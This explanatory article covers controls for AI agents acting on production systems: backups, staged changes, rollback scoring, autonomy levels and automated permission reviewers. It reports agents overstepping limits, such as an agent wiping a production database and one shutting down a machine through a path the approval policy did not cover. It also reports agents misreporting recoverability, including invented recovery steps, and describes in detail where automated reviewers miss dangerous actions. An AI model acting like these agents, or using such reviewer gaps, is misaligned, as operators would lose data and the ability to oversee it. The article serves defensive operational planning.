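An operator should check the provider's records before trusting an agent's account of what can be recovered. In 11% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it made false claims about what had happened. In one of these cases, it invented recovery steps.

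In the second case, which ended less well, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the production database of a personal website in late July 2026 and let it fix problems with the database's structure. Antipov (2026) relays the developer's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The Russian headline repeats the agent's message that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame.

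The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, and ran `prisma migrate diff`. This command compares two database structures, sometimes using a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The documentation warned against using the same address for the shadow and production databases.

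The command reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, the user accounts and the reviews. Prisma then began to rebuild the database structure from outdated files that didn't describe the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared completely.

Backups saved only part of the data, and the developer had to find the rest elsewhere. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The site wasn't critical to anyone. All of these accounts seem to depend on one person's post, which the database lists among its three reports.

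An approval gate might not have helped here. A command with "diff" in its name sounds like it only compares things, and a tired engineer could easily approve it unless the request showed that the address was production. A database role without permission to drop tables would have stopped the command. Madden says that Prisma 8 removes shadow databases. He is promoting a new version, but a change in the tool protects users who never read the warning.

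### What makes a restore work

A backup has to be stored where the agent can't damage it. PocketOS seemed to have lost its backups because, as Crane reported, one request deleted them along with the database. Another agent followed linked folders into a developer's live files and also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, so an agent that can delete the project can usually delete the history too.

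A safer arrangement keeps backups in a separate account. The backup program can add copies but can't delete old ones, and no credential that an agent might find gives permission to shorten the storage period. This costs a little more because the company sometimes has to store copies it no longer wants.

Delayed deletion is cheaper than a backup and, where it works, better. The provider hides the deleted resource but keeps the data for a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows, so cancelling the deletion restores everything. But it doesn't help with overwritten data. In the Prisma case, the database still existed and only its contents were gone. Delayed deletion also works poorly when a disk is full, because deleting a volume frees no space until the delay ends. The shop's agent may then look for a way around the delay.

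Point-in-time restore can recover data that was deleted or overwritten. The company keeps a regular full copy of the database and a continuous log of every later change, both outside the production system. To recover, an engineer loads the copy and replays the log up to just before the mistake. A live replica, a second database that copies the first as it changes, is no substitute because it repeats a deletion within seconds.

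Suppose an agent deletes a shop's order database at 5 p.m. and an engineer notices ten minutes later. The shop takes 60 orders an hour. If it relies on daily backups, its last copy is from 11 p.m. the night before and takes four hours to restore. If it keeps continuous logs, it loses at most one minute of changes and can restore the database in 30 minutes.

| | Daily backup, four-hour restore | Continuous logs, 30-minute restore |
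|---|---|---|
| Recorded orders lost | 18 hours, or 1,080 orders | 1 minute, or 1 order |
| Shop reopens at | 9:10 p.m. | 5:40 p.m. |
| New orders missed | 250 | 40 |

The recorded orders matter more, since those customers have already paid.

These figures apply only if somebody notices within minutes. If the agent wrongly cancels 500 orders on Monday and nobody notices until Wednesday, restoring the whole database to Monday's state would discard about 2,880 good orders. The engineer should instead restore Monday's state to a spare machine and copy back only the 500 orders. This works only if the company has kept the logs for at least two days, so it should keep them for as long as a mistake might go unnoticed.

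Finally, somebody has to rehearse the restore. Restore times grow with the data, so if the shop's 480-gigabyte volume takes two hours to restore, it will take four when it doubles in size. A rehearsal also reveals missing parts, such as an encryption key stored only on the server that failed. If the developer in the Prisma case had rebuilt the database from the same files on a spare machine, the two missing tables would have been obvious before the agent ran.

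### Holding changes back until a person accepts them

A restore repairs damage after it happens, whereas YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes away from the real files.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits, deletes or renames a file, it sees the change take effect, but YoloFS stores the change separately. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the disk or discards them; the agent can't commit them itself. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also block access to certain files until the user agrees.

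The researchers tested this on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. In one, the command ran a linter, a tool that checks code for errors, that also deleted source files. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, though it hadn't been told to look for any.

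In the other three tests, the agent accepted the damage as normal. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes back for the user to reject, so nothing reached the real files in any of the 11 tests.

But the tests had no human reviewers. A user who commits everything without reading it would make all three mistakes permanent, and the changes that reach that point are the ones the agent found plausible. Each project also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot, whereas a real software build can change thousands.

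YoloFS adds little overhead. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and user interactions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. File reads and writes stayed within about 2% of normal speed.

For production work, the main limitation of YoloFS is that it covers only files on the agent's own machine. Requests to a cloud provider go straight through, so YoloFS wouldn't have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. Holding changes back is also a poor fit for emergency repairs, because customers keep waiting until somebody commits the change. Staging works much better for edits to code and configuration than for restarts.

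### Trying a repair and taking it back

A repair to a live system has to take effect before anyone can tell whether it works. STRATUS, the research system with a separate undo agent, handles this with a rule called transactional no-regression, under which no repair may leave the system worse than it was.

Suppose STRATUS scores severity by the number of active alerts, and the incident starts with five. If the first repair raises the count to eight, the undo agent reverses that repair's actions, latest first, and the system tries a second repair. If that lowers the count to two, the system keeps it and continues from there.

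In its designers' tests, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on repair tasks from two benchmark suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Some of that gain may come simply from having more than one attempt.

The rule works only if every action can be undone and nothing else changes the system in the meantime. The score must also reflect the harm. If the agent deletes a volume that nothing is currently using, the number of alerts stays the same, so the rule would not trigger an undo. A sound repair, such as restarting a database, can also make matters worse for a minute, so the score must be measured after that disruption has passed.

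Cai and colleagues try to judge an action before it runs. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates each proposed action and combines its blast radius (B) with how easily somebody can undo it (r) into a rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the proposals for that incident. An action runs unattended at 0.6 or above and otherwise goes to an engineer.

Suppose the agent proposes a configuration rollback with a blast radius of 0.8 and a restart with a blast radius of 0.35:

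- **Configuration rollback (r = 0.90):** 1 − (0.8 / 0.8) × 0.10 = 0.90, so it runs unattended.
- **Restart (r = 0.10):** 1 − (0.35 / 0.8) × 0.90 = 0.61, so it also runs unattended.

If the restart is the only proposal, its own blast radius becomes the maximum, its score falls to 1 − 1 × 0.90 = 0.10, and it goes to an engineer. The restart would disrupt just as much in both cases, but it passes when the agent also proposes something more disruptive. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, however many services it affects.

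The values of r are also weakly supported. The 30 hand-labelled recoveries behind them average only six for each of the five action types. Small errors matter here. At half the maximum blast radius, a restart would reach the 0.6 threshold if its r were 0.20 instead of 0.10. Bindschaedler sorted several of the same actions by how a program would recover from them, and the two rankings don't agree very well:

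| Action | r in GuardedAct | Recovery method in Bindschaedler's system |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Compensating step |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | Exact inverse |
| Draining traffic | 0.20 | Compensating step |
| Restart | 0.10 | Run it again |

Bindschaedler treats removing a rate limit as an exact reversal, while Cai and colleagues give it half the score of a configuration rollback. They may mean different things by "undo", since removing the limit doesn't bring back the requests it rejected. An operator who uses such a score should calculate it from the company's own recoveries.

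In 500 trials on a demonstration application, GuardedAct restored the system to health in 87.4%, compared with 64.0% when the language model's repairs ran directly. It damaged 5.2% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 25.6% for direct repairs. When a repair failed its health check, GuardedAct reversed it 90% of the time.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile. GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a human, but the average recovery took 61 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for a real engineer to read and answer a request. Removing the gate lowered the recovery rate by 14 to 20 percentage points, but loosening it by cutting the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised the rate from 65% to 94%. Both could be true only if the recovery rate falls sharply somewhere below 0.3, which Cai and colleagues don't discuss.

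### A restored system and an agent with old beliefs

After a restore, the agent's memory may no longer match the system. Suppose the shop's agent copies the finance records from data-07 to an archive at 2 a.m. and notes that data-07 is now safe to delete. At 4 a.m., an engineer restores the archive to its state at 11 p.m. the night before. This erases the copy but leaves the agent's note in place. If the agent then acts on the note, it deletes the only remaining finance records.

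Wu and colleagues studied this problem in five systems that can save and restore an agent's work. Their paper is mostly about attacks, but the same failures can happen without an attacker. In one of their examples, an agent fixes a security flaw in a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the old file but keeps the record, so the agent submits the flawed version as tested. The coding agent Cline lets users restore the files and the agent's task history separately.

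The researchers ran 1,735 tasks, returned each to a randomly chosen earlier point and looked for mismatches:

| Problem after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made different choices the second time | 67.7% |
| The saved state left out something the agent needed | 67.2% |
| Saved parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside the agent's system had changed | 11.4% |
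| The agent had lost track of an effect that still existed | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any mismatch that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did, so these percentages don't show how often a restore causes harm. The last figure is low partly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services, whereas an operations agent's work has such effects all the time.

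Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 further tasks in which the agent made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and they interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 tasks, typically because the agent acted twice. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action it had never taken.

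So reordering the steps doesn't solve the problem. The service receiving the requests also has to guard against duplicates, for example by accepting a unique identifier with each request and ignoring any repeat. A payment service that does this won't refund a customer twice, even if the agent has no record of the first refund.

The simplest precaution after restoring a production system is to start the agent afresh. The engineer can tell it what she restored and to what point in time, cancel any approvals from before the restore, and have it repeat its checks. Notes with exact times and version numbers also help, because "now" means something different after a restore. Wu and colleagues found 222 uses of the word in the agents' saved state.

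### Rollbacks that remove other people's fixes

An agent can carry out a rollback correctly and still remove a later fix that someone else made. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem.

The longer a company takes to roll back a faulty release, the more likely the rollback is to remove a security fix too. Suppose one release in 50 contains a security fix. If five releases have followed the faulty one, the chance that a rollback removes at least one fix is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. After 40 releases, it is about 55%. An agent that releases code faster therefore makes its own mistakes harder to reverse, unless the company also notices them faster.

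GuardedAct would miss this problem because its simulation checks for slow responses and errors, and a service without its latest security fix usually runs normally. The gate would also allow a configuration rollback that removed a colleague's fix to an access rule, since configuration rollbacks always score at least 0.90.

Engineers can sometimes reverse only the faulty change, but this fails when later changes depend on it. If they have to go back to an older version, an agent with read access can list every change that would be lost, with its author and purpose, and mark the security fixes. The engineers can then roll back and reapply those fixes first, so attackers have less time to find the gap.

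## Choosing an arrangement for each kind of action

Backups and delayed deletion can repair some of the damage an agent does, but a company still has to decide which actions the agent may take alone. It has to consider error rates, how many hours its engineers spend, how long customers wait for repairs and how much data it could lose for good.

### The three arrangements in one calculation

Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a week to a company's live systems, and 1% of them, or two a week, are wrong. The other inputs are assumptions too:

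- Under full supervision, an engineer spends 3 minutes on each approval and rejects 90% of the wrong changes.
- A sandbox keeps 95% of wrong changes harmless and takes none of an engineer's time.
- Under advice only, an engineer spends 10 minutes checking and making each change, and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.
- Customers are waiting for 20 of the 200 changes, and an engineer takes five minutes to respond before she starts work on each.
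- Ten of the 200 are deletions. The agent gets 1% of those wrong too, and the company has no copy of the data.

| | Full supervision | Sandboxed credentials | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time per week | 10 hours | None | 33 hours |
| Harmful errors per week | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Extra waiting for customers per week | 2 h 40 min | None | 5 hours |
| Wrong deletions per year | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

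The sandbox does best on the first three rows and much worse than the others on the last, which assumes that the agent's role permits the ten deletions. Permissions can't block only the mistaken deletions, so ten deletions a week at a 1% error rate result in 0.1 wrong deletions a week. The sandbox has the fewest harmful errors, but all of them are wrong deletions, which are the worst kind.

If the role refuses deletions, the sandbox's 5.2 falls to zero, but a person then has to do that work.

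A backup is a less expensive way to reduce the permanent losses in the last row. If the company copies the data before each deletion and nine in ten restores work, those losses fall by 90% in every column, to about 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2 a year. On these numbers, a tested backup prevents as much permanent loss as an engineer who rejects 90% of wrong deletions, without the risk that fatigue will lower that rate.

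### Which assumptions change the ranking

The agent's error rate multiplies the errors in every column equally, so it doesn't change the order of the arrangements, but it does change the value of approvals. At $100 an hour, the 10 hours of approvals cost $1,000 and prevent 1.8 harmful errors, or about $560 per error. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, the same approvals would cost about $5,600 per error prevented. That might still be worth paying for actions on a database, but hardly for restarts.

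The engineer's catch rate matters more. At 50%, full supervision lets through one harmful error a week, which is worse than advice only. At the 60% Yan measured, it lets through 0.8 a week.

The sandbox beats a 90% catch rate only if it keeps more than 90% of errors harmless, and the 95% figure is a guess. In Bindschaedler's simulations, typed actions cut harmful incidents by about 69%. A sandbox that did no better would let through 0.6 errors a week, the same as advice only. His tests on a running application had much better results, so the figure for a given company is very uncertain until someone tests it.

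Somebody also has to write and test the sandbox's permissions, and some correct changes will fall outside them. If 40 of the 200 changes need an engineer's approval for that reason, the approvals take two hours a week.

The advice-only arrangement looks poor here, partly because of the assumption that engineers catch bad recommendations no more often than bad approval requests. That may be unfair, since no study has compared the two rates and an engineer who types the command herself might well catch more. The time required also depends on the number of changes. At 20 changes a week, advice only takes 3 hours 20 minutes, which a small company could accept.

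The table's figures also depend on every change going through the approval gate. But Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine through a path that the approval policy didn't cover. If 22% of wrong deletions bypassed the gate this way, full supervision would let through as many as advice only would. Withholding permission to delete doesn't rely on a gate, though the agent might still find somebody else's credential.

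### Why operators mix the three

A company can use a different arrangement for each kind of change. For example, it might let the agent make 150 small, reversible changes with sandboxed credentials, require an engineer to approve 40 riskier ones, and have people carry out ten deletions on the agent's advice.

| | Changes | Engineers' time | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 150 | None | 0.075 |
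| Approval | 40 | 2 h | 0.04 |
| Advice only | 10 | 1 h 40 min | 0.03 |
| Total per week | 200 | 3 h 40 min | 0.145 |

This takes about a third of the time full supervision takes and lets through somewhat fewer errors. If the urgent repairs are among the 150, customers don't wait for an engineer either. She also sees 50 proposals a week instead of 200, so she may read each more carefully, as Turan's fatigue model assumes.

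Operators can also apply two controls, the sandbox and the engineer, to the same action. Errors that get past the sandbox are ones its permissions allow, so they tend to look like normal work to the engineer as well. Harm would therefore occur more often than if the two controls failed independently, in which case only 5% × 10% of the two wrong changes would do harm, or one every two years.

### Google's levels and its control program

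Google defines five levels of autonomy, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe by what the agent may do without a person:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Investigate, decide and act | None |
| L1, assisted | Monitors and investigates | Approve and carry out every action | Advice only |
| L2, partial | Also carries out actions | Approve each plan first | Full supervision |
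| L3, high | Decides and acts alone in well-defined scenarios | Handle new kinds of incident | Sandboxed credentials |
| L4, full | Handles whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its approach as it goes | Set the limits | None |

A team reaches L1 mostly by adopting the tools. Moving from L2 to L3 is the hard step, because people stop checking each action beforehand. Google allows that move only for specific, bounded scenarios and after the agent has shown "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on incidents that human experts have verified.

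Google calls these verified incidents "Gold" data. The scoring is strict, so if the right repair was to roll back a specific program to a specific version, an agent that answers only "roll back" gets no credit. Google also uses program-generated labels, which take less work to produce, and checks a sample of them against Gold data to see how much they overstate the agent's accuracy.

Some labels in the Gold data may be wrong. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests what she did to fix it, and she accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves her some tedious work, but it is another prompt that a tired person can accept without reading. Google doesn't publish how often the labels are wrong, or what success rate an agent needs for promotion.

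The level depends on the request as well as the agent. An agent may request L3, but if the control program calculates a high risk or finds production in an unusual state, it drops the request to L2 and refers it to an engineer. Taking a group of servers out of service may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks, and a fixed permission would treat both cases alike.

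Engineers can also use Google's "Red Button" to withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once and to pause actions in progress. This is sensible to have in a severe outage, though every later action would then need approval from engineers who are already busy. A company that plans to rely on such a switch should practise working without its agents' L3 permissions.

### Microsoft's rule and what it wants instead

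Microsoft's current rule lets reads run, holds writes for approval and blocks deletes. It is easy to remember and doesn't need a model to judge risk. In the worked example, though, an engineer would still spend nine and a half hours a week approving 190 changes, nearly as much time as full supervision takes.

Microsoft is building an independent program, or guard, that would sort those changes by scoring each one's operation, target and evidence. A restart of an unresponsive test machine would go ahead, but the same restart would wait for a person if the machine were critical or the evidence were old. The guard should also have stopped the virtual machine shutdown, because two of the five safety checks were missing. GuardedAct, by contrast, scores how far an action reaches and how easily somebody can undo it, but not whether the reason for it is true.

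The evidence is the hardest of the three to judge, because the guard has to fetch the important facts itself, such as when the machine last responded to a health check. Microsoft hasn't explained how its guard will do this or published any error rates.

A guard can also do more than allow or refuse an action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six other responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If the shop's agent asked to delete everything in the log directory, a guard could narrow the request to files older than 30 days, or defer it until a backup finished. Tallam has tested the core of the policy software but has not tested the whole design with live agents.

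### Automated reviewers

Anthropic already sells something close to Microsoft's planned guard, although it built it for coding. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides which of the agent's actions may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Reads and searches run at once, along with actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later in version control.
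3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the reviewing model. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model reasons through the same request more carefully and makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

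The second look reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, among 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two together could be from about 9% to 30%.

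In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. This could be a bigger problem in operations work, where an alert often starts the task and there may be no user instruction to interpret.

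The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor text planted by an attacker could sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. But without them the reviewer can't check whether the evidence supports an action, which Microsoft wants its guard to do. A guard that reads evidence from trusted records might be able to check the evidence and still resist manipulation, but nobody has published a test of one.

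#### Auto mode against human reviewers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than prompts, though they may also reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

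This is the largest direct test of people at an approval gate, and they did very badly. An on-call engineer would probably catch more, because the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they may have guessed that the commands couldn't do any damage. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment.

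Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 operations and deployment tasks. Each task made the user's aim clear but left out how far the agent could go or how risky the work was. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

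Part of the reason is that the agent made 36.8% of the changes by editing files in the project folder, and those edits never reached the reviewing model. On cleanup tasks, where agents often edited a file when the usual command wasn't available, auto mode missed 92.9%. Even among the 160 actions the model judged, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Here is what each miss rate would mean for the two wrong changes a week in the worked example:

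| Reviewer and test | Wrong actions missed | Harmful errors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, dangerous commands | 86.4% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 11% | 0.2 |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.3 |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench | 81.0% | 1.6 |

The same product can therefore look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which actions are tested. AmPermBench is deliberately hard, and it dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. But incident work typically involves vague requests about live infrastructure, so an operator shouldn't expect the 11% figure.

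The rule about project files makes sense when a project contains only source code, since an edit does nothing until somebody releases it. But some infrastructure projects apply every configuration change automatically, so an unreviewed edit there can change production.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Operators may have to arrange this review deliberately, because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set another mode (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. When Claude Code runs non-interactively and reaches the limit on blocked actions, it stops, so a company that uses it overnight also needs an alert for that.

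#### Showing the reviewer what a command does

A reviewing model that sees only a command can miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and then gives the reviewing model a short report of the effects.

In one case, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a certain tool. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for it, but the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In another case, a database update also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user wanted.

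The sandbox added only about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed, and the typical report was under a kilobyte. The sandbox works well for commands that change local files. A request to resize a disk at a cloud provider has no effect in a sandbox, so the reviewer depends on the provider's dry run for such requests.

### How many clean runs justify a promotion

Google, Microsoft and others widen an agent's access after a period of good results. That period should be longer if the operator wants to demonstrate a lower failure rate.

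If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1%. In general, after *n* runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

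Sixty runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs if none fail, or about 474 if one does.

The count has to consist of similar cases. The worked example has 200 changes a week, so the agent could reach 300 in a week and a half, but mostly with routine changes that say little about deletions. Counting each kind separately takes longer:

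| Kind of action | How often | Time to reach 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 60 a week | 5 weeks |
| Delete data | 10 a week | 30 weeks |
| Switch to a backup site | Once a month | 25 years |

Microsoft's suggested trial of two to four weeks would cover at most 40 of these deletions. If all 40 went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

The runs also have to use the same model, instructions and tools. If the vendor replaces the model in week 20, the earlier runs are evidence about a different agent. Google partly gets around this by testing its agents every night on recent real incidents, so a new version can be tested on hundreds of old cases before it handles a live one. These tests show whether the agent picks the right repair, but not what happens when the repair runs.

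An operator can also overestimate an agent's reliability in two ways. It can count every approved action as correct, but the engineer may have approved it without reading, so somebody has to check the result. It can also restart the count after each failure and promote the agent once it completes 300 clean runs in a row. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually do that, so the operator should decide the number of runs and the acceptable number of failures in advance.

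The right limit on an agent's access depends on how much harm a failure could do. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network faults at Microsoft Azure. They took unnecessary action in up to 5% of cases, yet Malik reports no harm that customers could see. The system requires every action to be reversible and limits how many devices one action can affect, so it can tolerate more mistakes than a system that deletes data. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so the absence of harm is hard to interpret.

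Malik's agents move through five levels, from giving advice to changing their own procedures. To move up a level, an agent needs good results on several measures at once, including how often it fixes incidents without help, how often the system reverses its actions and how often people overrule it.

Demotion is automatic and usually covers only one kind of incident. If the agent starts failing at router faults, it loses autonomy for those faults but keeps it elsewhere. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to giving advice. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds. Still, automatic demotion seems a good idea for any operator, because an agent can start failing even after the 300 clean runs.

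### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), begins its discussion of risks with excessive privileges.

The guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high". Its examples, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, are resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in its own summary, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. In July it added that they should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges (Australian Signals Directorate,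 2026).

Most of this fits what Google and Microsoft do, but the examples need some interpretation. Restarting a service is one of the first things operators let an agent do alone, yet a strict reader could call it a system reset. Restarting one of ten identical servers by mistake does much less harm than restarting the only database, so the potential harm of an error is a better guide than the name of the action.

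Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority goes into more detail about how people should be involved. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent's tools let it do from how much it may decide for itself. It then describes four levels of human involvement:

- a person approves every action;
- a person approves significant steps, such as any write to a database, and can take over at any time;
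- a person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database;
- a person observes, and may check the work afterwards.

IMDA accepts that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale, so it recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also wants companies to audit the reviewers, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Those numbers are useful but ambiguous, because an engineer who approves 97% of requests in four seconds each may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. The company could find out which by planting a few bad requests.

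None of these documents sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test runs. An operator has to choose both.

### One grade for each action on the shop's disk

At the shop, the disk under the order database is 95% full at 3 a.m. and will fill at about 8 a.m. Each of the agent's four possible actions gets its own grade:

| Action | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Unattended | Read-only credential, with secrets kept elsewhere |
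| Enlarge the disk | Unattended, in a sandbox | This disk only, up to 1,400 GB |
| Delete old log files | An engineer approves | A list of exact files, with no transaction logs |
| Delete the volume that looks unused | Advice only | No permission to delete any volume |

The agent has to read the logs before it can suggest anything useful. The main danger is a leak, and requiring approval would do little to prevent one because nobody can read every log line before the agent does.

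Enlarging the disk is the urgent action. It is hard to reverse exactly, but a mistake costs only money, and the cap limits how much. If the shop has never let the agent do this, it could require approval for the first 60 enlargements across all its databases. If none failed, that would be evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, which seems good enough when a mistake costs so little.

Deleting log files is riskier, because transaction logs may be among them. A program should check the list of files for transaction logs before the engineer reviews the full list. If the shop later moves the transaction logs to a different disk, this action could become safe enough for the sandbox, even if the agent itself hasn't improved.

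The shop probably deletes a volume only a few times a year, so the agent could never complete enough deletions without error to justify letting it work unsupervised. Having a person do them also adds almost no extra work. An engineer can ask the finance team what is on data-07, make a fresh copy and delete the volume herself if nobody needs it.

So at 3:01 the agent adds 200 gigabytes, extends the file system and checks that the database can use the new space. The disk now has room until about 4 a.m. the next day. The agent lets the engineer sleep, and she decides about the log files and data-07 in the morning. If the cloud provider refuses the request, or the free space doesn't increase, the agent wakes her straight away, while she still has nearly five hours to fix the problem.
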